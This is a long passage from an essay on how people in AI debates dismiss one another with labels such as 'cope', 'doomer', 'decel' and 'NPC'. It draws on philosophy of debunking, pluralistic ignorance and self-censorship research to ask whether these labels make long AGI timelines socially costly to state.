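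In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026), co-author of *The AI Con*, objected that the label portrays people like her as frightened, badly informed or wishful, when many opponents of AI are organising against data centers, defending their working conditions or trying to stop companies from taking their art. She was also answering Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had said on a podcast that critics who think AI is a scam and will go away are leaving the conversation about how to limit its harms. He wanted more of them to test AI on the hardest tasks they could find. Bender refused, because she doesn't think it is her job to help technology companies prove that their products are useful.

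Her refusal makes sense if her objection is to who owns AI and who suffers from it, since a more capable system could make those problems worse. But it puts her in a weaker position to judge what AI can't do. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the related complaint that a person can dislike a technology and still do something about it, but not while ignoring it. That is fairer than accusing a critic of denial, because anyone can check whether the critic has looked at recent systems without guessing at their feelings.

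These essays are better evidence of how far the charge has spread than of how people talk in San Francisco. Mounk admits he isn't "deeply enmeshed in tech circles", and Carl wrote for a magazine of general ideas.

### The retort as an argument

People who post "cope" don't set out premises, but the charge seems to amount to this:

1. You believe that AI will not do X.
2. Believing this comforts you.
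3. You believe it because it comforts you.
4. So your belief can be dismissed.

The first step is often wrong. Tolentino wrote that she finds AI "gross" and worries that it makes its users lonelier, but she wasn't predicting what it will be able to do. Bender's argument is mainly about power and labour. Even a skeptic who does make predictions may doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030 but expect AI to take over most programming. An opponent who rebuts a more sweeping claim hasn't answered that skeptic.

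The second step is plausible for a translator who says that AI will never translate novels well, since she would like to keep her job, but less so for an investor who owns a fortune in AI shares and concludes that progress has stalled. A commenter on Mounk's essay thought that companies were investing trillions to earn billions, and that "the reckoning is coming". If he is right, many people will lose their savings, and it is hard to see how that would comfort him.

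Even if the translator's belief does comfort her, that may not be why she holds it. She might have reached it by comparing dozens of machine translations with the originals, and only then felt relieved. To tell the difference, it would help to know whether she thought the same before anyone threatened her job, whether she would accept equally thin evidence for the opposite conclusion, and what she did the last time a machine managed something she had called impossible. A friend might know all this, but a stranger who replies "cope" to her post almost certainly doesn't.

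The stranger may still feel confident. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) reviews the psychology of bias and describes a "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias much more readily in others than in oneself. People judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases, and judge others by their behaviour. Disagreement makes this worse. In one experiment, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the US president than students who supported it did. Someone who is sure that AGI is near will therefore tend to suspect doubters of coping, whether or not they are.

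Ballantyne, a philosopher, also describes a line of reasoning he calls dogmatic dismissal. Someone using it here would reason that AGI is coming soon, so a skeptic who is clever and has read the same papers must be biased. Anyone confident of anything could use the same reasoning to dismiss everyone who disagrees, including people who know far more.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

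C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, attacked the fourth step in a 1941 essay. Suppose a man has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. Lewis wrote that you could study the man's psychology for years without learning whether this is wishful thinking, and that you can only find out by doing the sum yourself. If he got it wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why. Futility Closet (2023) reprints the passage, in which Lewis calls the habit of skipping the sum "Bulverism", after an imaginary founder named Ezekiel Bulver. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another line from the essay, which says the Bulverist tries to show that he has only reasons for his view and the other man only causes.

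Dismissing a skeptic's view as "cope" is an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. But some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also supports it. Showing that someone would have thought otherwise in other circumstances isn't enough to discredit their belief either. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* points out that a person brought up by flat-earthers would probably believe that the earth is flat, but that gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round. Similarly, "You'd think differently if you worked at a lab" may be true of nearly every skeptic without showing that any of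 them is mistaken.

Lewis's example is convenient, though, because anyone can check a man's accounts in an afternoon, and there is no similar way to check whether AGI will arrive by 2030. People who can't judge the technical arguments have to rely partly on what others tell them, so it matters why those others believe what they say.

Ballantyne borrows a case from another philosopher, David Christensen. You are at a school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can now give his opinion less weight without assuming that you were right about Kirsten. But if he is also a professional judge of such contests, trained to set aside his feelings about his own students, being Aksel's father may no longer be enough reason to discount his opinion. So to discount someone's opinion this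 way, you need reason to think that a certain factor distorts judgments of this kind, that it applies to this person, and that nothing you know about the person offsets it.

By this standard, it is reasonable to be a little wary of an illustrator who says that AI will never draw well, and of a lab employee with valuable shares who says that AGI is two years away. Either might have offsetting credentials, such as a good record of published forecasts. The blind spot Ballantyne describes also gives listeners a reason to doubt their own impartiality. He compares us to a pilot at high altitude who knows that lack of oxygen impairs judgment without the victim noticing. She can't rely on feeling clear-headed, so she needs an oxygen gauge or some other check that doesn't depend on how she feels.

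Discounting a person's word is also much less than showing that they are wrong. Suppose that a listener gives AI a 50% chance of matching good literary translators by 2030, and that two translators tell him it won't. The first is so frightened that she would say this whatever the evidence, so her opinion tells him nothing and he stays at 50%. The second has studied the systems. If AI were going to fall short, there would be an 80% chance of her saying so, and if it were going to succeed, there would still be a 40% chance. Her answer raises the probability that AI will fall short:

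(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 67%

If he later learns that the second translator was just as frightened as the first, he should go back to 50%, his estimate before he met her. Her fear is a reason to disregard her opinion, but it isn't evidence that AI will succeed. If she also gave him an argument, such as a list of puns she says no system can handle, he can test it on the systems whatever her motives were.

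People can be frightened by headlines, and many have needed comfort about dangers that never came, so a skeptic's coping doesn't by itself show that AI is powerful. It may be some evidence when the skeptic has watched AI take over part of their own job.

Some views deserve to be called denial. Ballantyne discusses members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs from space and reject them anyway. When someone has seen evidence that strong, bias is a fair explanation of their error. The same now applies to anyone who has watched AI write working software and still says it can't. But informed people who share the same evidence still disagree about when AGI will arrive, so "AGI won't arrive before 2035" isn't denial in this sense. Mounk uses "denialism" both for claims about the present, which readers can check (his first kind), and for a forecast (his third).

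Stevens is a good test case because his distinction between denialism and denial is sound, which can be checked in a dictionary, but he also has an apparent motive for making it. He writes for the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and the website that published his reply is devoted to the idea that humans are exceptional. A Bulverist could conclude from this that he needs AI to be unimpressive, without checking the distinction.

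### Hearing about the critics first

People also accuse critics of coping when no critics are present. A new employee at a lab may hear at dinner that economists will tell her AI is a bubble, and that they say so because they can't face what is coming. When she later meets an economist who says this, she already has an explanation for the economist's view.

Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, examines this kind of warning, in which a speaker makes a claim and tells the listener that she will later meet evidence against it, but that this evidence is misleading or already taken into account. Begby, a philosopher, argues that a listener with good reason to trust the claim usually has good reason to trust the warning too, so she may rationally give the contrary evidence little weight when it turns up. He thinks manipulators can exploit this to "inoculate" an audience, but that the practice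 also has honest uses. A doctor who warns a patient about a false vaccine rumour does much the same thing.

In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) doubts that the warning has any force of its own. If you ask a stranger for the time and she says it is two o'clock but warns you that others may say four, you should trust her less, because she has revealed that there is a disagreement. If a law professor gives the same kind of warning about a Supreme Court decision, you can justifiably ignore a man at a bar who contradicts her. Butzer thinks this is because you already trusted the professor more, and would have ignored the man without any warning. But if she warns you about other law professors, you should become less sure of what she says, because she has told you that equally qualified experts disagree with her.

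Butzer also discusses an objection by Thomas Kelly, in which a coin toss decides which of two equally good experts you meet first. Kelly thinks it would be absurd if the first expert's warning about the second could settle what you ought to believe. Begby accepted this, but answered that warnings do matter when the listener has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the critic. The new employee is in roughly that position, because she has reason to trust colleagues who build the systems and may never have heard of the economist.

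But if Butzer is right, the dinner conversation should have made her less confident straight away, because she learned that some economists disagree with her colleagues. In practice, "they're in denial" probably distracts people from this. Butzer's argument covers only warnings that mention the opposing view without discrediting the people who hold it. "Cope" does discredit them, since it gives the listener a reason to distrust the economist. Whether she should accept that reason depends on what her colleagues know about economists' motives, and engineers have no special expertise in that.

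Begby points out that the retort can also come after an opponent's testimony, as in "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" Most uses of "cope" online are a shorter version of this reply.

When a whole group discredits outsiders in this way, it may become an echo chamber. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, whose members don't hear the other side and can leave the bubble by hearing it. Members of an echo chamber do hear the other side but have learned to distrust anyone on it, so hearing more may only harden their views. Nguyen adds that echo chambers usually contain beliefs that turn disagreement into confirmation. For example, members who expect enemies to attack them will feel vindicated when somebody does.

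If people mock AI because its progress frightens them, as Rosenberg's theory holds, then louder mockery could suggest that AI is progressing faster. But followers of the theory would expect more hostile articles whether AI was improving or had disappointed everyone, so they couldn't use the articles to work out which was happening.

The San Francisco AI scene doesn't fit Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber very well. To belong to an echo chamber, people have to share certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust outsiders. But the scene's conferences invite doubters such as Timothy B. Lee, and its forecasters read and cite people who expect AGI in the 2040s. Smaller circles within the scene may fit the definition better. Critics who haven't used recent models probably get the least trust, and some of that distrust is reasonable. As Nguyen says, everybody relies on shortcuts to decide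 whom to believe, because nobody has time to check everything.

### Skeptics who were wrong

Skeptics can still be wrong, and some have been. In his 2025 reply to Mounk, the essayist Freddie deBoer called what language models could do well "neat tricks". In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he argued that the models don't reason at all, and that they were unsuitable for much serious work because they often produced false information and people would have to keep checking the output.

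In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations describing the flow of fluids can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. People who expected AI to produce only neat tricks were wrong about mathematics, however one defines reasoning.

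A person who answered deBoer with "cope" in 2025 would have turned out to be right on that point, but without giving him a reason to change his mind. A good reply would have been that a computer program can check a mathematical proof line by line, so a system that makes many mistakes can keep trying until a proof passes. This would have shown deBoer where his argument about checking was weakest. It would also have shown where the argument still had some force, since no program can certify a medical diagnosis or the translation of a novel in the same way.

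People can also underestimate AI without wanting it to be weak. Carl says the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that a set of very hard problems would resist AI for "several years at least". A month later, an AI solved a quarter of them. Tao had reasoned that there was almost no relevant training data. That was a sensible concern, though it mattered less than he thought, so it would be odd to attribute his mistake to a need for comfort.

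Motivated doubt surely exists as well. In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, May suggests that writers, artists and academics have strong reasons to want AI to fail, because it has made some of their work more tiresome, may compete with them, and threatens the status they get from being clever. Anger at the technology companies added to this in 2024 and 2025, when many of their leaders fell in line behind Trump. He thinks these feelings lead people to seize on bad arguments. This plausibly explains why a bad argument against AI might be popular, but someone still has to show that the argument is bad. It also does not apply to every doubter, since programmers and investors have doubts too.

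### Explaining the believers

Skeptics also explain believers' views instead of answering them, and some do so by pointing to money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* observes that companies building large models constantly promise that AGI is only months or weeks away, and argues that this promise tips many debates about AI in their favour. An executive raising billions does have an interest in short timelines, so by Ballantyne's standard it is fair to discount the executive's word. That is not a reason to discount the proof of the Navier–Stokes result, which anyone with the right software can check without trusting OpenAI.

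Others point to religion. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) calls the dispute between techno-optimists and doomers "sectarian", because both expect enormous changes soon and disagree about whether the changes will be good. DeBoer traces the hype to widespread dissatisfaction with modern life and to people's tendency to think their own time must be the most important in history. He lists earlier prophecies, including one by a Xhosa girl who persuaded her people to kill their cattle so that the British would leave. The killing led to a famine.

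As a diagnosis of believers, deBoer's list is open to the same objection as "cope". But it also contains an argument about base rates, since people have often predicted that the world was about to be transformed and have nearly always been wrong. That is a reason for caution, though its strength depends on what one compares AI with. DeBoer chooses prophets and the Human Genome Project, which disappointed many of its admirers, while Mounk chooses the Industrial Revolution. To judge which comparison is better, one has to look at AI itself rather than at either man's temperament.

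Believers also accuse each other of cope. Carl's second kind of cope is optimism, and someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can see it in a founder who looks forward to a life without work. An opponent can explain away almost any opinion about AI by saying that the person who holds it finds it comforting.

| Opinion | The comfort an opponent can find in it |
|---|---|
| AGI is far off | The speaker's skills and status are safe |
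| AI is a bubble | Rich people the speaker dislikes will lose money |
| AGI is near and will be wonderful | No more illness, ageing or dull work |
| AGI is near and may kill us | The speaker is living at the turning point of history |

These opinions can't all be true, but each is comforting in some way, so finding that one is comforting doesn't help a listener choose between them.

Such explanations can also be false. DeBoer wrote that he suspected Mounk was angry at Tolentino because Mounk secretly had language models do most of his writing and felt judged by someone who didn't. Mounk denied it and called the sentence libellous. DeBoer added a note saying that he believed Mounk but still thought the suspicion had been natural.

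## "Doomer", "decel" and "NPC": names for opponents and outsiders

People say "cope" to dismiss an opinion, and they also have names for people who hold the wrong opinion or none at all. "Doomer", "decel" and "accelerationist" are names for rivals in the argument over AI, and using one at least acknowledges that the person has a position. "NPC" and "normie" are names for people who haven't noticed the argument or ignore it.

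### Where the names come from

Before the word was applied to AI, internet users called people "doomers" for despairing about oil, overpopulation or the climate. Calling someone a doomer about AI therefore suggests that they are gloomy by temperament and that AI is only their latest reason. The word also rhymes with "boomer". *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), the best-known portrait of the rival camps, ran in the print New Yorker as "O.K., Doomer", a play on "OK boomer", the phrase young people use to brush off their elders.

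"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". In her lexicon on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun calls it "a beautiful turn of phrase" and an all-purpose slur for anyone who wants more than zero regulation of technology. It therefore applies equally to someone who wants a single safety test and someone who wants AI banned. The word also echoes "incel", which adds a sexual insult, and Sun lists "low-T", for low testosterone, as a related term.

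The critical theorist Benjamin Noys borrowed the word "accelerationism" from the science-fiction writer Roger Zelazny and applied it to a school of thought he opposed, whose members wanted to speed up capitalism to transform society. The AI version grew out of live audio chats on Twitter. Its most vocal member was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google researcher who posted as "Based Beff Jezos". Marantz reports that the group chose the name "effective accelerationism" to mock effective altruism, the charitable movement that pays for much of the research on AI risk.

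"NPC" began in tabletop role-playing games, where the person running the game controls the "non-player characters", and passed into video games, where designers script characters such as shopkeepers and villagers in advance. In 2016 an anonymous 4chan user turned the NPC into a cartoon of a person with no thoughts of their own. "Normie" is a word for a normal person, used by people who don't feel normal themselves. Marantz's normies live "anywhere other than the Bay Area or the Internet" and dismiss the whole debate as science fiction or corporate hype.

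| Name | Fault it implies | What would clear the person of it |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Fear has spoiled their judgement | Becoming more hopeful |
| Decel | They are timid and in the way | Giving up the demand for rules |
| Accelerationist | They are reckless or greedy (admirers say bold) | Accepting some limits |
| Normie | They are conventional and poorly informed | Reading about AI |
| NPC | They have no mind of their own | Perhaps nothing |

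None of these names fits an economist who has read the forecasts and expects AGI in 2060. She isn't frightened, she may dislike regulation, and she knows the argument well. Sun's line that the NPCs "don't know that AGI is coming" doesn't describe her either, because "know", like "realise", presupposes that AGI *is* coming, so anyone who doubts it sounds uninformed. Sun's lexicon has no term for an informed skeptic, perhaps only because such people don't annoy anyone enough to be given one.

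### High agency and the permanent underclass

The opposite of an NPC is someone with "high agency". Sun's examples are getting a dream job by emailing a stranger and, even more so, quitting that job to grow strawberries. Some people in tech had used the term since the mid-2010s, but she thinks chatbots made it popular, because once anyone can get expert knowledge from a machine, the drive to use it is what's scarce. In 2025 AI agents could "barely share a Google Doc" unaided, so initiative looked like an advantage people would keep. Sun warned that this could change within two years, and agents have improved greatly since.

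The NPC in Sun's sketch has spent seven years at the same big technology company and uses his annual raise for a surfing trip to Hawaii. Most Americans would call that success, but he ranks low because he lacks ambition and because of his tastes and politics (he always votes Democrat but doesn't know why).

He will probably end up in the "permanent underclass". The phrase depends on an argument about AGI. If machines can do most work, people with money can rent as much labour as they like, and people who have only their labour to sell can't earn their way up. Governments and employers would also have less reason to look after people they no longer need. Sun credits Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine with naming this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich states that can neglect their citizens. The argument assumes that nobody shares out the gains, and Sun notes that AGI could instead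 make everyone richer. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years has little reason to worry about this now, so joking about the permanent underclass is a fairly good sign of short timelines.

Sun writes on jasmi.news that the memes about escaping the permanent underclass and the "great lock-in" are "mostly jokes, of course". The lock-in was a burst of hard work planned for the last four months of 2025. She doesn't say this about "decel" or "NPC", though her sketch of the NPC is plainly comic.

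She thinks the jokes express young tech workers' anxiety about who will win and who will lose. Her evidence is a handful of encounters. An investor told her that she was "lower class" for earning $180,000 a year, then complained that friends invited him to party weekends in Greek villas and he couldn't afford to host one. A young man at a book club was ashamed that his OpenAI bonus would bring him only another $300,000, when others were getting $1 million. People in any boom might say such things, so the stories are better evidence of anxiety about rank than about AGI. The two may be hard to separate in people who think that AGI will soon permanently set everyone's rank.

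### Names people accept and names they refuse

One reader replied to Sun, "I'm a high agency NPC". The reply has to be a joke, because a real NPC wouldn't notice that he was one. Nobody can seriously call himself an NPC, so the word stays just as insulting when used about someone else.

"Accelerationist", by contrast, is a name that supporters use for themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen added "E/acc" to his profile on X, and supporters put a fast-forward symbol beside their names. In an early explanation that Marantz quotes, Verdon said that friends who worked on powerful technologies were depressed at hearing that they were bad people, so he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". A critic who calls Andreessen an accelerationist now only repeats his own description of himself, and has to explain what is wrong with being one. Sun says that AI safety people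 wish they had a slur half as sticky as "doomer" or "decel". They may lack one partly because their opponents have already adopted the obvious candidate.

People who want AI slowed down don't seem to have adopted "decel". Those in Marantz's article show their position by putting a stop or pause button beside their names. "Doomer" is somewhere between adopted and rejected. Marantz uses it throughout, often with some affection, but many of the doomers he met called themselves "weirdos", "nerds" or "weird nerds". Those names describe them as odd, which rationalists don't much mind, but not as afraid.

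Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, a magazine popular with the safety crowd, told Marantz that the accelerationists saw her side as pedantic nerds who got between them and their profits. She said this was fair "on all counts" but not necessarily an argument that her side was wrong.

Effective altruists chose their own name, but some people in the movement later found it hard to drop. After the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's richest donor, Marantz interviewed people who had gone to its conferences and lived in its group houses but wouldn't call themselves effective altruists. One was wearing an effective-altruism T-shirt at the time. Refusing a label does little good when the listener has other evidence, and it can make the speaker seem to have something to hide.

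### "Doomer" in Washington

The insults reached television in 2025 with Mountainhead, Jesse Armstrong's satirical HBO film about four very rich technology men who start planning coups during a poker weekend. MacLellan's (2025) viewers' guide, *From 'chunky numbers' to 'Decel'*, explains "decel" as an insult among techno-optimists and p(doom) as an inside joke. Armstrong learned the vocabulary from YouTube interviews and many hours of the investors' podcast All In. One of the podcast's hosts, David Sacks, was by then the White House adviser on AI.

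That June, Sacks told an Amazon conference in Washington about a "doomer cult". Struyk reports in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears* that the speech came days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Sacks complained that the cult exaggerated job losses, underestimated growth and wanted restrictive regulation, a description that could also fit a labour economist with no view about extinction.

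In August Sacks said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He mainly meant the prediction that one AI would rapidly improve itself and leave every competitor behind, according to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He pointed out that the leading models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking each other. That counts against a single runaway winner, but several evenly matched companies could also lose control of what they build. Sacks added that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He was skeptical about AGI and used "doomer" against people who thought it was close.

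The chipmaker Nvidia applied the word more broadly in September, when Congress was considering a bill that would make chip companies offer their AI processors to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. In a statement printed in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), the company said that an earlier Biden-era export rule was "based on doomer science fiction" and shouldn't come back. The New York Times (2025) reported that Nvidia's lobbyists were also blaming AI doomers for the new bill, to the surprise of the Republicans behind it. Its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks of Indiana, had defended it as an "America First" measure to keep chips from the country's enemies, but lobbyists who called it "doomer" could avoid discussing China.

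By November Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces Sacks's figure of $1 billion to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had added up a few wealthy effective altruists' donations to work on AI risk. The donations are real, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. If he's right, money spent on warnings about extinction can't explain much of the distrust. He also said that a risk is no less serious because rich people believe in it, which is the same objection people make to "cope".

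Two months later, Fortune (2026) described the "so-called AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good. In the polling Sacks had cited, only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, so a large share of the country may count as doomers by this definition.

Some of the people who had used the word then began to sound like doomers. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered reviewing powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* joked that the doomer industrial complex now included a growing number of federal agencies. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Officials could share some of the worry without adopting the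 name. In July, however, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the government wouldn't require licences, in an interview reported by PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*.

In September 2026 Donald Trump joined in, though his preferred word was "hoax". Basu (2026) recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fears about AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also phoned the All In podcast's summit while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage, and told the crowd of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu calls Trump "an AI accelerationist" as a plain description, with no quotation marks in the original.

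The insult hasn't obviously scared off donors. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money in the midterm elections. The largest accelerationist committee had started with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, but took in no new donations in its latest quarter.

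### Insiders as targets

Amodei is an insider who runs one of the leading labs and expects AGI soon. Yet *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies have made him the face of "doomerism". A political adviser's memo that circulated in the White House that September named him among the people who built effective altruism, and said the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline". Amodei says he isn't a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said of the term, "I don't identify with that terminology."

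Amodei's forecasts only partly explain the attention he gets, since Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also called for slower AI development that month. Curi and Caputo's sources say his politics also make him an easy target, and one official thought him "a little too weird" for Trump.

He can expect little comfort from the most worried people in the scene, some of whom think that companies like his shouldn't exist. Marantz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky mocks the labs for a "disaster monkey" strategy, in which each rushes to be the first to grab a poisoned banana. Yudkowsky himself co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, and only later decided that such AI would probably kill everyone.

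Researchers with major technical achievements also get called doomers. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In 2024, when the US government was about to appoint him to its new AI Safety Institute, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called him "a leading AI doomer" and cited reports of a staff mutiny over the appointment. The article gave his forecast as a 50/50 chance of AI wiping out humanity, although his 50% also covered outcomes other than extinction.

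Huang, by contrast, has said that AGI is already here, and in an Axios interview, *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called the idea that it will end humanity "complete nonsense". Sacks thought AGI was overhyped, so he and Huang disagree about it at least as much as Huang and Amodei do. Yet the president has listened to both Huang and Sacks, and not to Amodei, whose p(doom) is high. Among safety researchers at a dinner in Berkeley, Amodei might well have the higher standing, and Huang's confidence would count against him. A long timeline can't have one fixed effect on a person's standing, because different audiences disagree about who deserves the most respect.

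Doomers and accelerationists still go to the same parties. In 2023 Marantz visited the Neighborhood, a shared house near Alamo Square where the two camps met to argue, drink soft drinks and watch Oppenheimer. That November Verdon and his allies held a party for 300 people at a San Francisco nightclub, under a banner that read "ACCELERATE, OR DIE". The musician Grimes, who was the DJ, said from the stage that she disagreed with the party's sentiment and thought people should find safer ways to build AI, and everybody danced to the house track she played next.

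## Whether the vocabulary makes long timelines costly to state

Grimes could tell a club full of accelerationists that she disagreed with them and still get everybody to dance. People who depend on the scene for a job or a recommendation may risk more by disagreeing. The social cost of stating a view is the standing, invitations, jobs or credibility that someone loses by stating it. Being argued with isn't a cost in this sense. Suppose an engineer says she expects AGI in 2045. If a colleague spends an hour attacking her forecast and then asks her to join his project, she has lost only the hour. She loses more if he nods politely and never asks for her opinion again.

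The economist Glenn Loury makes a similar distinction in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* (2026). He thinks scholars and journalists learn to live with being refuted but worry more about being "classified", which happens when listeners decide from a remark what kind of person made it.

### How silence can feed itself

Loury had described the mechanism decades earlier in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), an essay on political correctness. One of his examples is a part of south Florida where everybody hates Fidel Castro. Someone there who suggests studying whether to normalise relations with Cuba in effect announces that he doesn't care what his neighbours think of him. They ask what type of person would say such a thing, and hardly consider whether he has a point.

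People who share a group's values usually care most about staying in good standing with it, so if the group shuns anyone who makes a certain remark, they will avoid it even when they have private doubts. Those who still make the remark will mostly be people who don't share the group's values, so listeners who suspect them will often be right. That keeps the penalty going, and the loyal doubters stay quiet.

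In the AI scene, listeners probably care less about whether a speaker is loyal than about whether he is well informed. Suppose they think that 100 of 200 speakers are well informed about AI, and that 30% of the well informed and 80% of the rest say their timelines are long. A listener who knows nothing else about a speaker starts with a 50% chance that he is well informed. After hearing a long timeline, the listener should lower that to 27%, because only 30 of the 110 people who state long timelines are well informed. Some of the well-informed people with long timelines notice this and stop mentioning their forecasts, which makes a long timeline even stronger evidence that a speaker is poorly informed.

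| Who still states a long timeline | Well informed | Others | Chance that such a speaker is well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has one | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Half of the well-informed doubters go quiet | 15 | 80 | 16% |
| Ten more of them go quiet | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| Half of *both* groups go quiet | 15 | 40 | 27% |

The numbers are invented, but the result in the last row holds for any numbers. If both groups fall silent at the same rate, the penalty doesn't grow. The spiral happens only if the well-informed doubters fall silent faster. That is plausible, because many of them work with believers or would like to, while a critic in an English department far from San Francisco has little to lose by speaking.

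Silence also misleads newcomers about what experts believe. Suppose a newcomer asks 100 well-informed people for their timelines, and 30 say "long". If half of those 30 stop answering, she will hear "long" from 15 of the remaining 85, or 18%. If ten more stop, the figure falls to 7%. She will conclude that the experts are converging on short timelines, although none of them has changed their mind.

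The penalty can also shrink. If poorly informed people start to expect AGI soon, perhaps because it is often in the news, a long timeline becomes a weaker sign of ignorance. Once only 30% of them give one, the same share as among the well informed, it no longer helps a listener judge whether the speaker is well informed. Speakers can also avoid the penalty by giving reasons. Suppose 24 of the 30 well-informed doubters can give a detailed argument for their forecast, but only 8 of the 80 poorly informed ones can. A listener who hears a long timeline with a detailed argument should put the chance that the speaker is well informed at 24 in 32, or 75%, which is higher than before she spoke. The penalty falls on people who give only a number, as people often do at parties and on X.

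In his 2026 lecture, Loury adds that most public speech now reaches several audiences at once, and that the risk to the speaker depends on the harshest of them. A forecaster who posts on X may be writing for six colleagues who know how carefully she works, but future employers and strangers who like to argue can also read the post.

He also expects moderates to leave the conversation first. The 1994 essay compares them to people who hoard good coins and spend bad ones. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves, and the people who don't mind being taken for zealots do the talking. In arguments about AGI, that would leave people who expect it within two years and people who think AI is a scam. Many arguments on X look like this, but extreme opinions also get more attention, so this could happen even if nobody were afraid to speak.

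### Misjudging what other people think

Loury describes doubters who stay quiet knowingly, but people can also stay quiet because they are wrong about what others believe. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something, act as though they accept it, and assume that everyone else is sincere.

Much of the research is about students and alcohol. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, in which students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than their friends and than the average student. This can't be true of students on average, so they were overestimating how comfortable others were. Over time, the men's own attitudes moved towards the one they wrongly attributed to others. In an earlier survey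 by other researchers, almost two-thirds of students chose a moderate statement about drunkenness as closest to their own view, and fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive ones. But over 60% thought one of the permissive statements represented the attitude on campus.

Schroeder and Prentice then tested whether correcting the misperception would change how much students drank. In their first weeks at Princeton, 452 new students attended one of two kinds of discussion. In one, they learned about the misperception and talked about it. The other covered how to make responsible decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the others. The drinking was self-reported, and only some of the original students took part in the follow-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests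 that people feel freer to depart from a norm once they learn that others have doubts about it.

Anyone could run a similar test at an AI house party. Each guest would write down the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, then guess the median answer in the room. If the guesses were much earlier than the actual median, long timelines would be more common among the guests than they had assumed.

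### Punishing doubters to look sincere

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, wanted to know why people keep following some norms they privately doubt. They suspected that people who go along with such a norm will also punish anyone who breaks it, to make their own agreement look sincere.

In their first experiment, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine, two of them identical and the third the same wine with vinegar added. Each student then saw ratings from four invented tasters, who praised one of the identical wines and mostly rated the other below the one with vinegar. Just over half of the students followed them at least partway, rating the second identical wine below the first. Another invented taster then rated the two wines equally. Finally, the students graded everyone's ability as a taster. Those who had gone along with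 the group graded the dissenter lower than the others if they graded in public, but higher if they graded in private.

The second experiment, with 76 students, used a passage of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where a C is 2 and an A is 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four invented readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Again, students who had joined in the praise graded the lone critic lower than everyone else in public, but about the same in private.

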